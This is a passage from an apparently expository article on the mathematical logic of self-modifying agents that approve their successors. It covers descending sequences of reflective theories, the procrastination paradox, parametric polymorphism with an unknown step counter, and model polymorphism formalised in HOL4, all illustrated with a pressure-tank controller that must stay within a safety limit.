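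The post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies the same idea to truth instead of proof ("waterfall" is MIRI's name for these sequences). Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own whole language. The usual remedy is a hierarchy of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences that mention only lower ones. The post reverses the order, so that True_n applies to sentences that mention only predicates with higher numbers. This change alone appears to reproduce the naive sequence, since a theory with a truth predicate for the next level can usually prove that level sound. The post therefore adds Herreshoff's condition.

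The philosopher Stephen Yablo's paradox shows that the guarded version is still unsound. Let Y_n be the sentence "according to True_n, every Y_m with m greater than n is false". If Y_n holds, then Y_(n+1) and all later sentences are false. But Y_(n+1) asserts that all the sentences after it are false, so it is also true. The theory therefore refutes Y_n for every n. But if all the sentences are false, each of them is true, so no interpretation of the predicates over the ordinary numbers satisfies the theory. A reply to the post adapts Hilton's proof to show that a slightly altered version is at least consistent, though it leaves open which sentences count as mentioning only higher predicates. For a core, truth predicates have the same defect as the guarded axioms, with no compensating advantage.

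### Trusting only safety claims

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a way to keep the guard and avoid the false theorems. Their sequence, which Fallenstein describes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, comes from the same workshop:

T_n = PA + "if n does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent".

T_n proves T_(n+1) consistent, because PA can check the condition for any particular n. The consistency proof follows Hilton's, but with smaller steps. If ZFC were inconsistent and n were the first code of a contradiction, T_n would be PA, T_(n−1) would be PA + Con(PA), T_(n−2) would add the consistency of T_(n−1), and so on back to T_0. ZFC proves all of these theories consistent, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

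It follows that T_n is sound. Its only axiom beyond PA is true because T_(n+1) is consistent, and a theory whose axioms are all true proves only truths. The derivation that made Herreshoff's theories prove ZF inconsistent fails here. It needed T_n to prove that if T_(n+1) proves a certain existence claim ("some number encodes a contradiction"), then that claim is true, and the consistency of T_(n+1) is not enough to guarantee this.

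It does supply enough for a pressure limit. By the argument in the first section, consistency gives reflection for every Π1 statement. Fallenstein verifies that this meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's criterion of action whenever the goal is Π1 and a program can check whether the agent performed the action. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", for a world that a computer could simulate. For the plant, G can be "the pressure never exceeds L". Under the model, this is a Π1 statement even when the plant's future includes an unlimited series of replacement cores, because the cores are programs too. A core using T_0 can install one that uses T_1 and acts only on proofs of G. That core can install one using T_2 under the same condition, and so on forever. The planner can no longer use up the allowed upgrades by proposing a thousand trivial ones.

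The theories still get strictly weaker at each step. T_n proves that every Π1 theorem of T_(n+1) is true, and the extra axiom of T_(n+1) is a Π1 statement, so T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) proves. T_n also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, which T_(n+1) cannot. If a measure assigns ordinals to theories and never ranks a theory below one it contains, the ordinals along the sequence can only fall or stay the same. Ordinals cannot fall infinitely often, so they eventually stop changing. The proof-theoretic ordinal is such a measure, so after finitely many upgrades every later core has the same one.

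Fallenstein conjectured that the theories have ordinal ε0, the same as PA, from the start of the sequence. On the usual measure this is correct, since each T_n is PA plus one true Π1 axiom, and such axioms do not raise the ordinal. In an upgrade, a core loses a statement about the consistency of one artificial theory, which a proof about valves would hardly need. The sequence doesn't literally meet Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's demand for no steady loss of strength, but it comes much closer than the finite chains did.

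A plant has reason to use T_1, even though T_0 contains all the other theories, because a core using T_0 can approve a core using T_1 but not another core using T_0. If a plant always had to prefer the stronger theory, it could never use T_0 either, since T_0 + Con(T_0) is stronger still. As in the finite chains, a core can rely on machines using theories further down the sequence but not on those using its own theory, so naturalistic trust is still missing.

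The engineers also have to believe that ZFC is consistent. This assumption is mild, and Fallenstein shows how to weaken it. If the guard refers to contradictions in T_0 itself, the sequence is consistent as long as one can add consistency statements to PA any finite number of times without contradiction. Checking the guard is trivial in practice. If numbers encode proofs as ordinary text, a number below 10^18 has room for only seven characters, so no plant will ever carry out enough upgrades to reach a number that encodes a proof.

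### How much trust an endless chain can carry

Logicians had known for decades that sequences like Christiano and Fallenstein's exist. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently answered yes, and the theories can even be sound extensions of PA. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives the second half of the theorem as well, which is that there is no such sequence for which PA proves the general statement "for every n, T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent".

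This limits what the plant's engineers can guarantee with a proof in PA. Each core can approve the next, and the pressure stays within L, but PA does not prove that every later core can approve its own replacement. With Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence, an engineer who assumes that ZFC is consistent can prove this, because the guard then holds for every n. The lack of a PA proof does not endanger the tank, because the unproved statement is about the plant's ability to keep upgrading.

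A promise to answer every vent request needs 1-consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved that computable descending sequences exist at this level too. Their theories consist of EA, an arithmetic much weaker than PA, plus a sentence φ_n, which reads roughly as follows:

IΣ_2 proves a false existence claim, by a proof with code p, and one can iterate Π2 reflection over EA p − n times.

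IΣ_2, one of the fragments of PA used to define slow consistency, is sound, so no such p exists among the ordinary numbers and φ_n is false. Pakhomov and Walsh show that φ_n nevertheless has no false Π2 consequences. In any structure where φ_n holds, p is nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number. One can subtract 1 from such a number any ordinary number of times without reaching 0, so the sequence, which counts down from one, never ends.

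A core would be better off with true axioms, which a construction by Łełyk and Walsh provides. The construction can start from any sound theory, such as PA. T_n is PA plus "T_(n+1) is 1-consistent", provided that every existence claim with a proof numbered n or less in a certain stronger theory is true. The stronger theory allows any finite number of iterations of 1-consistency over PA. Because the stronger theory is sound, the condition always holds, and T_n can prove that it holds using an example for each of the finitely many claims. All the axioms are therefore true. A chain of cores built on this sequence could guarantee both the pressure limit and an answer to every vent request, through endless upgrades.

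Computable sequences are no longer possible at 2-consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program lists a sequence of theories that starts with a 2-consistent theory and in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. The proof again uses renumbering. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists, and assume D.

1. "For every n, T_n proves that T_(n+1) is 2-consistent" is a true Π2 statement, because it says that for every n some proof exists. It stays true after the deletion of T_0.
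2. T_0 is 2-consistent, so it does not contradict any true Π2 statement, including the one about the shortened sequence.
3. T_0 also proves that T_1, the first theory of the shortened sequence, is 2-consistent.
4. Putting these together, T_0 is consistent with the claim that the shortened sequence is an example of what D describes. So D is consistent with basic arithmetic.

Basic arithmetic plus D therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. So D is false. The argument does not apply to 1-consistent theories, because step 2 requires T_0 to be compatible with every true Π2 statement, and 1-consistency does not guarantee this.

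2-consistency amounts to soundness for Π3 statements. In the plant, one such statement is that the average pressure settles at its target, meaning that for every margin there is a time after which the average always stays within that margin. No endless, computable chain of cores can start from a 2-consistent theory and have each core trust the next about all Π3 statements. A finite chain can provide this trust, since stepping down from T+1000 gives a thousand upgrades with trust in all of arithmetic.

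If the theories only have to be consistent, they can prove much more about each other. In 1988, Albert Visser constructed a computable sequence in which each theory proves full uniform reflection for the next. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, T_n contains those reflection axioms as long as no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF. Visser's sequence is close to Herreshoff's, which came a quarter of a century later. Visser's theories are not even 1-consistent, so a core using one of them proves that its successor is reliable about venting and the average pressure, but only its conclusions about the pressure limit are safe to act on.

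### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov each asked whether 2-consistent theories could form a descending sequence if the sequence did not have to be computable, for example if producing it required solving the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how each theory refers to the next. This makes no difference for a computable sequence, because running the program gives the next theory. Otherwise each theory has to refer to the next by a description, which can be more or less complex. A Σ1 description is one that a program could eventually confirm. The table restates their results for 2-consistency in terms of a chain of cores.

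| What T_n refers to | Endless sequences exist | No endless sequence exists | For a chain of cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axioms of T_(n+1), by a description of them | With Σ2 descriptions, and with Π1 descriptions over a somewhat stronger base theory | With Σ1 descriptions | A core can endorse "whatever theory fits this description", but cannot always tell that its successor's proof checker fits it. |
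| The program that lists the axioms of T_(n+1), by a description of it | With Π2 descriptions | With Σ2 descriptions | Endless endorsement is again possible, but only of whichever program fits a description too complex for even a solver of the halting problem to apply in general. |
| That program itself, with its code in view | Only at lower levels: computable sequences for consistency and 1-consistency | With Σ2 descriptions of the sequence, if each T_n proves that some program fits the description of the next | A core that reads its successor's code can have endless trust about pressure limits and vent requests, but not about long-run averages. |

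The positive results do not rescue the 2-consistent chain for a core. In the simplest construction, T_n is PA plus the sentence "the theory that fits the description at n+1 is 2-consistent". A program could print these theories one after another. The theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh therefore implies that they cannot all prove the 2-consistency of the next theory as printed. They prove it only of the next theory as described, and for some n, T_n cannot prove that the printed theory and the described one are the same. The chain stops there, because a core has to approve a particular program. Turing's completeness theorem had a similar weakness, since it depended on a disguised description of a familiar theory.

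All these sequences look contrived. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, notes that every known endless descent in consistency strength comes from self-reference or some other logical trick, while the theories that mathematicians use in practice appear to be well-ordered by strength. Nobody has explained this contrast, partly because nobody has defined "natural theory". For sufficiently strong forms of trust, even contrived sequences are impossible. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories that describe sets of numbers as well as numbers. No endless sequence of these theories exists, computable or not, if each must be sound for statements of the form "for every set of numbers, ..." and prove that the next one is too. Being contrived is not in itself a reason to distrust Christiano and Fallenstein's theories, whose axioms are true if ZFC is consistent. But engineers would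 be choosing those axioms only to keep the chain going, since nothing about the plant requires them.

### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows how agents' behavior goes wrong when trust extends too far. Agents 0, 1, 2 and so on take charge one after another, and their shared goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Agent n reasons in T_n and searches for a proof that some later agent will press the button, within a fixed time limit given by a simple formula. If it finds a proof, it leaves the button alone and hands over to its successor. Otherwise it presses the button.

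Suppose the theories are Herreshoff's, so each T_n trusts T_(n+1) about everything. From the source code of agent n+1, T_n can prove that this agent either presses the button or finds a proof in T_(n+1) that some agent after it will. T_n trusts any such proof, so in either case it can conclude that some agent after n presses the button, which is what agent n was trying to prove. The same argument works for every n, so with a reasonably generous time limit every agent finds its proof, and none ever presses the button.

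Each agent has followed its rule correctly, yet each T_n has proved the false Σ1 statement that there is a time at which somebody presses the button. The agents' reasoning is in effect an induction with a step but no base case. The theories are still consistent, so they have models, but in those models somebody presses the button at a nonstandard time, later than every moment the agents will live through.

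The general theorem does not depend on Herreshoff's guard. Suppose a program lists theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ... that extend PA, and each proves full uniform reflection for the next. Then T_0 is true only in nonstandard structures. If it were true of the ordinary numbers, it would be 2-consistent. Since each theory also proves that the next is 2-consistent, this would contradict the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh.

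The agents' reasoning relies on two assumptions. The first is that T_n trusts T_(n+1) about existence claims. Christiano and Fallenstein's theories don't satisfy it, because consistency gives trust only in Π1 statements. An agent using one of them may learn that its successor has a proof that somebody will press the button, but it cannot conclude that anybody will. The second assumption is that every agent can establish its trust within a time limit that the theories can prove to be finite. The sound sequence for 1-consistency satisfies the first assumption but not the second. T_n can prove that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent only after a search finds an example for every existence claim with a proof numbered up to n, and this search eventually takes longer than any such limit allows. Since the theories are sound, an agent leaves the button alone only if a later one will press it, so some agent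 runs out of time and presses it.

For the plant, adding a deadline removes the problem without any new logic. "Every vent request is answered within 60 seconds" is a Π1 statement, because a single late answer would refute it, so Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence covers it. With the deadline, a core that still has an unanswered request at the 59th second cannot leave it to a successor that takes control a minute later.

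## Parametric polymorphism: one theory with an unknown step counter

In the chains described so far, each new core has to use a weaker theory than its parent. Benja Fallenstein found a way for every core in an endless chain to use the same theory. The theory contains a number, κ, whose value the axioms do not specify. A core approves a successor if it can prove that the tank will stay safe for the next κ steps. The proof cannot depend on κ's value, so the engineers can later interpret κ as any number.

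*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (Fallenstein, 2012) introduced the idea with a game. The player starts with a score of one, and an opponent presents the source code of a program. The player can take the winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double the score and let the new program make the next decision, in which the opponent presents another program. The player should double only for programs that will never self-destruct and will never hand control to one that might. The first proof that a program could play this game well contained an error, which *How to cheat Löb's theorem* (Fallenstein, 2012) corrected.

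The corrected theory, T_κ, adds to T a symbol κ for a natural number and, for every formula φ, the axiom

for every x, if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

The axioms refer to the theory they belong to, which the diagonal lemma allows. In "T_κ proves φ(x, κ)", κ is only a symbol in the text of a proof, so whether such a proof exists doesn't depend on κ's value. The value matters for the condition κ > 0 and for the conclusion φ(x, κ − 1).

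Marcello Herreshoff raised the worry that T_κ might prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent, because the sentence 0 = 1 doesn't mention κ and replacing κ by κ − 1 leaves it unchanged. But the axiom for 0 = 1 also requires κ > 0, which T_κ cannot prove, so T_κ proves only that it is consistent if κ > 0. Adding the axiom κ = 12 gives a new theory that proves T_κ consistent but does not prove its own consistency, so there is no conflict with Löb's theorem.

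### Why the axioms are true

If T is sound, the axioms of T_κ are true whichever natural number κ stands for. Fallenstein proved this by induction.

- Read κ as 0. The condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms claim nothing, and the axioms of T are true by assumption.
- Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Everything T_κ proves is then also true when κ is n, because logic derives only truths from truths. Now read κ as n + 1. If T_κ proves φ(x, κ) for some number x, then φ(x, n) is true. This is exactly what the new axiom concludes, since κ − 1 is now n.

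The engineers can carry out this argument, but the core cannot. The argument relies on a notion of truth for every sentence of the theory's language, which T_κ cannot define, by Tarski's theorem. If T_κ could carry out the argument in some other way, it would prove its own consistency. Engineers who use PA as T can carry out the argument in ZFC, so the device requires them to believe only that ordinary mathematics is right about arithmetic.

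T_κ is closely connected to Turing's hierarchy, because replacing κ with n throughout a proof in T_κ gives statements that T+n can prove. At κ = 0 the new axioms are vacuous, so T is enough. At κ = 1 they state a form of reflection for T, which T+1 can prove, and so on. A single proof about κ therefore replaces infinitely many proofs, one at each finite level.

Fallenstein took the name from programming. In 1967 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey distinguished two ways for one operation to work on many types of data. Addition is "ad hoc" because adding whole numbers and joining pieces of text need different code. A function that returns the length of a list is "parametric" because the same code works whatever the list contains. Fallenstein's example is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Its type is "from α to α", where α can be any type, so a program can apply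 the function to itself, with α standing for a different type in each use. A parent and its successor likewise both use the theory T_κ, but the parent interprets the successor's κ as one less than its own.

### Approving an identical successor

To apply this to the tank, divide time into steps and let each core control the plant for one step before handing over, possibly to a copy of itself. An action b consists of a valve command for the current step and a choice of successor. A core can also shut the plant down, which T can prove safe forever from any pressure within the limit. Define

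Safe(b, n): if the core performs b, the pressure stays within L for the next n steps.

A core performs b only if it has a proof of Safe(b, κ) in T_κ. If it has no such proof for any action, it shuts the plant down.

Suppose b is to issue a harmless valve command and then install S, a successor that follows this rule with the same theory. T_κ proves Safe(b, κ) as follows.

1. By S's source code, every action b′ that S takes is either a shutdown or an action for which T_κ proves Safe(b′, κ).
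2. By the new axiom, if κ > 0 and T_κ proves Safe(b′, κ), then Safe(b′, κ − 1).
3. So if κ > 0, the pressure stays within L for κ − 1 steps after S takes over.
4. A calculation shows that it stays within L during the first step as well, which makes κ steps in all.
5. If κ = 0, Safe(b, κ) is a claim about no steps at all, so it is trivially true.

The parent never works out what S will do, because b′ appears only within the scope of "every action". This meets the Vingean principle and lets S be more capable than its parent. The derivation does not depend on how long S searches for proofs, so a core can approve a successor that searches far longer than the core does.

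The axiom has the variable x because of step 2. An early draft of *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* had a separate axiom for each sentence, but Fallenstein noticed that this was not enough, because the agent has to reason about all possible programs at once.

Take κ = 3 and call the cores A0, A1, A2 and A3. The table shows what A0's proof amounts to on this reading.

| Core | Controls | Value of κ when A0's proof relies on this core | What A0 can count on |
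|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Step 1 | 3 | Steps 1 to 3 are safe |
| A1 | Step 2 | 2 | Steps 2 and 3 are safe |
| A2 | Step 3 | 1 | Step 3 is safe |
| A3 | Step 4 | 0 | Nothing |

The countdown appears only in this one reading, and the plant does not become unsafe at step 4. A3 acts on its own proof in T_κ, which is also valid for κ = 3 or κ = 3,000,000, as is A0's proof. If the pressure exceeded L in step 700, for example, Safe(b, 700) would be false. But T_κ proves Safe(b, κ), and everything T_κ proves is true when κ is 700. The same argument applies to every other step, so the pressure never exceeds L, however many upgrades the plant goes through.

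The parable of the thesis advisors suggested that something has to decrease along any chain of trust. Here the theory stays the same, but the value of κ used to interpret the parent's proof decreases. Nobody has to fix the starting value, so there is no limit on the number of upgrades.

Fallenstein's game does not require parametric polymorphism. In the discussion under the first post, Wei Dai and others proposed programs that "quine", or refer to their own source code. One such program doubles the score whenever it can prove that the next program is equivalent to itself. Dai later asked Fallenstein for a problem that κ solves and quining does not, and Fallenstein had no example ready. Yudkowsky objected that quining treats self-modification differently from other actions. A quining program that built a copy of itself out of transistors would have no special reason to trust the copy. T_κ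 does better here because the core applies the same test, Safe(b, κ), whether b opens a valve, rewrites its own code or assembles another machine.

### What a core cannot prove

No core can prove that the plant will be safe forever merely from the fact that its successors act on proofs in T_κ. Suppose a successor requires proofs that the pressure will never exceed L, with no mention of κ. Its parent can conclude only "if κ > 0, the pressure will never exceed L", which is weaker than what it has to prove. Adding the condition to what the successor must prove doesn't help. If the successor proves "if κ > 0, the pressure will never exceed L", the parent can conclude only "if κ > 1, the pressure will never exceed L", and the bound on κ rises by one for each earlier generation.

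More generally, T_κ proves a statement that does not mention κ only if T already proves it, since one can replace κ by 0 throughout the proof. Fallenstein called the first version of the theory "rather weak" for much the same reason. But the theory is stronger than this suggests for goals limited to κ steps. One example, with PA as T, is the routine from Turing's hierarchy that opens the inlet only if it finds a contradiction in PA+n. T_κ can prove that PA+n is consistent if κ > n, so in that case the routine is safe. If κ is n or less, only a fixed number of steps matter, and the core can check them by calculation. T_κ therefore proves that the routine is safe for κ steps, whatever n is, whereas PA alone could not certify the routine for any n.

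The shift from κ to κ − 1 also limits how far cores can rely on other machines. Suppose an automated theorem prover that works in T_κ displays a lemma of ordinary arithmetic. A core can conclude that the lemma holds if κ > 0, which is enough for a proof about the next κ steps because the case κ = 0 is trivial. This handles the example from *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, at least for goals of this form. But if a neighboring core has proved that its own tank is safe for the next κ steps, the first core can conclude only that the tank is safe for κ − 1 steps. The lost step doesn't matter with a successor, which takes over one step later, but a neighbor is already running. The neighbor could make up for the lost step by proving safety for κ + 1 steps, but this doesn't work when two neighbors rely on each other, because each would have to prove safety for one more step than the other.

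Engineers who want more strength for statements without κ can add an axiom such as κ > 5. The new theory includes all of T+6. But a core that uses it can vouch only for a successor with κ > 4, which can vouch only for one with κ > 3, so the added strength runs out after finitely many successors. Fallenstein's first post proposed adding κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on all at once. This is consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms. But a core that uses T_κ with all of them is in the same position as one that uses T+ω. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) includes Fallenstein's note *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*, so researchers were already considering the loss of strength within months of the founding paper.

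Goals must also fit the step counter. The pressure limit and a promise to answer vent requests by a deadline both divide naturally into steps, but a promise to answer them eventually does not. In 2014 Nate Soares described this as a limitation of the basic method. He said Fallenstein had a more powerful version, using ordinals, for goals of the kind "do this eventually, but you may wait before choosing a deadline". He added that some goals were still hard to express in that version, for reasons close to the procrastination paradox.

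### Kosoy's oracle and the transfinite counter

Vanessa Kosoy, posting as Squark, wanted to use the device for agents that try to achieve high expected utility. A horizon of κ steps seriously limits such agents. If the utility depends only on what happens within κ steps, an agent that can prove nothing about κ cannot prove any useful bound on the utility.

Kosoy's first version removes κ from the time limit. The agent consults an oracle, a black box that answers questions of the form "is κ greater than n?". It may perform an action b if, for some n, the oracle confirms that κ > n and

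T_κ ⊢ κ > n → (Do(b) → G).

The oracle secretly always answers yes. Shifting the interpretation of the successor's oracle by one lets a parent approve a successor of the same design, and the chain never ends.

The difficulty is that T_κ describes κ as an ordinary natural number, so an agent using it can prove that the oracle will eventually answer no and that the chain will then break off. Kosoy called this a delusion. Soares asked about a case where somebody must eventually press a button, and pressing it is the fallback action for an agent that lacks a proof. Kosoy agreed that the agents would put it off forever. What they prove about κ is true for every finite κ, because some agent then gets the answer no and presses the button, but the real oracle never gives that answer.

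Kosoy's remedy was to allow only goals for which any failure shows up after finitely many steps. A large enough finite κ then gives the same answers as the real oracle up to the failure, so the agents' proofs rule the failure out. The pressure limit is one such goal. Kosoy saw the oracle version as close to Herreshoff's guarded sequence, since both avoid a loss of strength and are open to procrastination. Kosoy preferred the oracle version because it does not depend on an arbitrarily chosen unprovable formula.

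In May 2014 Kosoy tried to remove the delusion by letting κ stand for an infinite ordinal. An agent that establishes κ ≥ ω can prove that the chain will never end. For its successor to be able to prove this too, it needs κ ≥ ω + 1, and for all later agents to be able to prove it, κ ≥ ω·2. It needs κ ≥ ω·3 for every agent to be able to prove that all its descendants can prove this.

Soares objected that ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the chain would still be finite. Kosoy replied that the ordinals never decreased, because each successor's oracle answered a slightly shifted question. But Kosoy later found an error elsewhere and withdrew the construction, though not the version with finite κ. The proof replaces κ by κ − 1, but an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor. A parent at ω would have to choose a particular finite number for its successor, just as a core at T+ω must.

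### What an agent would mean by κ

MIRI's researchers jokingly called κ "the number of ineffable mystery", and in 2013 Soares raised the serious objection that it is unclear what κ represents to an agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe T_κ. The engineers can substitute any number for κ, but to an agent reasoning in T_κ it is one particular number. As Soares described it, the agent allows that its descendants may be inconsistent after step κ, but is indifferent to this because its goal covers only the steps up to κ.

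A sensible agent would have no reason to care about the first κ steps and ignore the rest. Assigning probabilities to different values of κ would not help much. Any probability distribution over the natural numbers makes κ > n less and less likely as n grows, so the agent would neglect the distant future for reasons that have nothing to do with the tank.

The objection is much less serious for a verified core. The core checks proofs and needs no beliefs, so it is enough that the engineers can interpret what it checks. The objection matters more for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's larger aim of modeling a sensible agent. Soares described the construction as a technical victory over the obstacle rather than a realistic design for an agent's beliefs.

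The method also depends on T being a theory of the natural numbers. The soundness proof handles "for every x" by going through the numbers one at a time, which works because each number has a numeral that can appear in a proof. Most sets have no such name, so a stronger theory such as ZFC needs a different argument. A later version of the method replaces the counter with set-theoretic universes.

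## Model polymorphism and its implementation in a theorem prover

Engineers may want a core that reasons in set theory, for example to describe the tank's pressure with real numbers and differential equations. Model polymorphism adapts the idea behind the counter κ to this case. It interprets a successor's theorems as statements about a set-theoretic universe, which is a set so large that the axioms still hold when "every set" means only "every member of this set".

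*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) traces the first peer-reviewed presentation of the idea to a conference paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014). That paper describes an agent with an untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes an action together with a proof. The agent performs the action only if the proof shows that the action's expected utility is at least that of a fallback action. The tank's core resembles this agent, with the planner as the suggester and a shutdown as the fallback.

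The fallback has to be simple. Fallenstein and Soares also consider the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting program, whose fallback is to continue unchanged. Because such a machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, it cannot rule out that its unchanged version will find a contradiction. A contradiction would justify any action, including, by luck, the best one, so the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

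Fallenstein and Soares define expected utility in the language of set theory, which makes ZFC a natural choice for T. Löb's theorem then stops the agent from approving a successor of the same design, as before. By Tarski's theorem, ZFC cannot even define truth for statements about all sets. But it can define truth inside a single set M, and it proves that if the axioms of a theory hold in M, so does everything the theory proves. This gives the core a detour from "the successor has a proof of φ" to φ itself:

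1. Find a set M in which the successor's axioms are true. Then φ is true in M.
2. Show that φ means the same in M as it does outside. Then φ is true.

Step 1 requires an assumption, because T cannot prove that its own axioms have a model. Step 2 restricts what φ can be about. The successor's proof is valid in every model of the axioms, so it doesn't depend on which M the parent will use.

### Statements that mean the same in every universe

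Let φ be the statement that the pressure is within L at tick 40. A finite table of the simulated tank's state at each tick shows whether φ is true. M contains this table, and checking one row against the next gives the same result inside M as outside. The same is true of any finite computation, including checking a proof.

Safe(c) is about all ticks, so M must also have the same natural numbers as the surrounding theory. In a model with nonstandard numbers, a search that never ends can appear to succeed at a tick that no clock will reach. The universes used here meet this requirement, so a statement of arithmetic holds in them exactly when it holds in the surrounding theory. Such statements include those about the pressure limit, the answering of vent requests and the long-run average pressure.

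The agreement extends beyond arithmetic. Such a universe contains every subset of each of its members, and therefore all the real numbers and all the functions from real numbers to real numbers. A differential equation has the same solutions inside it as outside. Even the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, has the same truth value inside and outside.

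A statement about sets of unlimited size can change meaning from one set-theoretic universe to another. For example, "There is a set-theoretic universe" is false inside the smallest universe and true outside it. If a utility function depended on that statement, a parent could not use its successor's conclusions about utility. It is hard to see why a model of a tank would depend on such a statement.

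### A copy of the logic inside HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out both steps of the detour in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which gives each expression a type, such as "truth value", "number" or "function from numbers to numbers". HOL is much stronger than PA but weaker than ZFC, which proves HOL consistent.

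Reflection requires two copies of the logic. The user works in outer HOL. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic, with its formulas and proofs as objects that the user can reason about in outer HOL. Ramana Kumar and other collaborators had already built inner HOL, extending work by John Harrison, and had proved that every formula provable in inner HOL is true in all its models. A model assigns a non-empty set to each type and a member of the appropriate set to each expression. These sets come from a type µ, and the theorem assumes only that the members of µ behave like sets under the basic axioms of Zermelo's set theory.

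By this theorem, a proof in inner HOL yields a statement about members of µ. If φ is about numbers, the model has some set in place of the numbers and a set of pairs in place of each function on them. Fallenstein and Kumar still had to connect the statement about members of µ to φ.

They did so with a translation called to_inner, which pairs the values of a type one-to-one with the members of some set in µ. Any such pairing works, so they used HOL's choice operator to pick one. Truth values and functions need separate translations because HOL's semantics fixes their representations. A tag on each translated value distinguishes values of different types.

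A program of about 1,800 lines then proves a "certificate theorem" for a given expression. In Fallenstein and Kumar's example, the expression is Suc x, the number after x, and the theorem is that evaluating the inner expression Suc x in the model gives the translation of the actual number after x. The program starts with the smallest parts of an expression and works upwards. For example, it uses a general theorem to combine the certificates for a function and its argument into a certificate for the function applied to that argument.

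At first, these certificates hold only if the model interprets every symbol correctly, so the program must also build a model that does. It starts with a basic model from the earlier work and replays the user's definitions one by one, adjusting the model after each. The axioms introduced by each definition are true in outer HOL, and the program uses certificates for them to show that they are also true in the adjusted model.

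According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), HOL's own polymorphism caused the most important difficulty that the theory had not revealed. A single symbol, such as the one for the length of a list, can apply to infinitely many types, and the model would have to interpret it correctly for all of them. The program avoids this by adjusting the model only for the finitely many cases that the given formula uses.

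### From "provable" to "true"

Suppose inner HOL proves φ. Then φ is true in every model of inner HOL, including the one the program has built. By the certificate, the value of φ in that model is the translation of φ's actual truth value. So φ is actually true. Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem is:

If µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

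The type of individuals is HOL's basic infinite type. A size is strongly inaccessible if it is uncountable, the set of all subsets of any smaller set is still smaller, and the union of any smaller number of smaller sets is also smaller. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that if µ has such a size, one can define a membership relation on µ that satisfies the set-theoretic axioms.

The theorem does not conflict with Löb's, because HOL cannot prove the condition on µ. It applies even to a false φ, where it amounts to the claim that inner HOL does not prove φ if µ is large enough. Fallenstein and Kumar also proved a uniform version, in which φ is about a variable number v and the proof in inner HOL only has to cover the particular value of v. A number can encode a program, so this version covers all possible successors at once.

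The theorem does not cover formulas that mention µ, because µ would then have to fit inside one of its own members. This restriction matters when a successor has to approve further successors. The successor would have to use the theorem within inner HOL, and so would need to assume that a strongly inaccessible µ exists. But the theorem justifies in outer HOL only what inner HOL proves without that assumption.

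One can put the assumption into φ by using a second type, ν, in place of µ. Outer HOL then needs two inaccessibles, with µ larger than ν. In general, to trust proofs that assume n nested inaccessibles, one has to assume n + 1. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore define LCA(t), short for "large-cardinal assumption", to mean that µ is the largest of t nested inaccessibles, all larger than the type of individuals. LCA(0) says only that µ is at least as large as that type. Their program proves, for any property Safe(t, v) that doesn't mention µ or other type variables:

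If inner HOL proves "for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)", then for every t, if LCA(t+1), then Safe(t, v).

The proof uses the t + 1 nested inaccessibles in outer HOL to build a model of inner HOL that contains t of them. Fallenstein and Kumar say this model can differ slightly for each t, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

### The tank through two replacements

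Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the theorem with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that approves replacements. The same reasoning works for the tank. Let a version v consist of a control routine for the valves and a core that decides which version may come next. Define:

- Safe(0, v): the pressure stays within L for as long as v is in charge.
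- Safe(t+1, v): Safe(0, v) holds, and so does Safe(t, w) for every version w that v would accept as its replacement.

Every core has the same rule. It accepts a version v only with a proof in HOL of

(R) For every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

Let A be the first version. The engineers prove (R) for A as follows.

- For t = 0, they verify that A's control routine keeps the pressure within L. This is ordinary program verification.
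- For t = s + 1, they assume LCA(s+1). Any version w that A accepts comes with a proof of (R) for w. By the theorem, Safe(s, w) holds. Since this is true of every such w, Safe(s+1, A) holds.

The argument uses only two facts about A, that its routine is safe and that its core applies the rule. The planner can therefore give the same proof for a successor B that also applies the rule, even if B has a different routine and a faster proof search. Nobody has to predict which versions B will accept, so the Vingean principle is satisfied.

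Suppose B replaces A, and C later replaces B. The case t = 2 of the engineers' proof then gives a guarantee for all three versions.

| Version | Who proves (R) for it | Value of t at which the guarantee uses this proof | Nested inaccessibles assumed | Pressure within L under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The engineers | 2 | Two | A, B and C |
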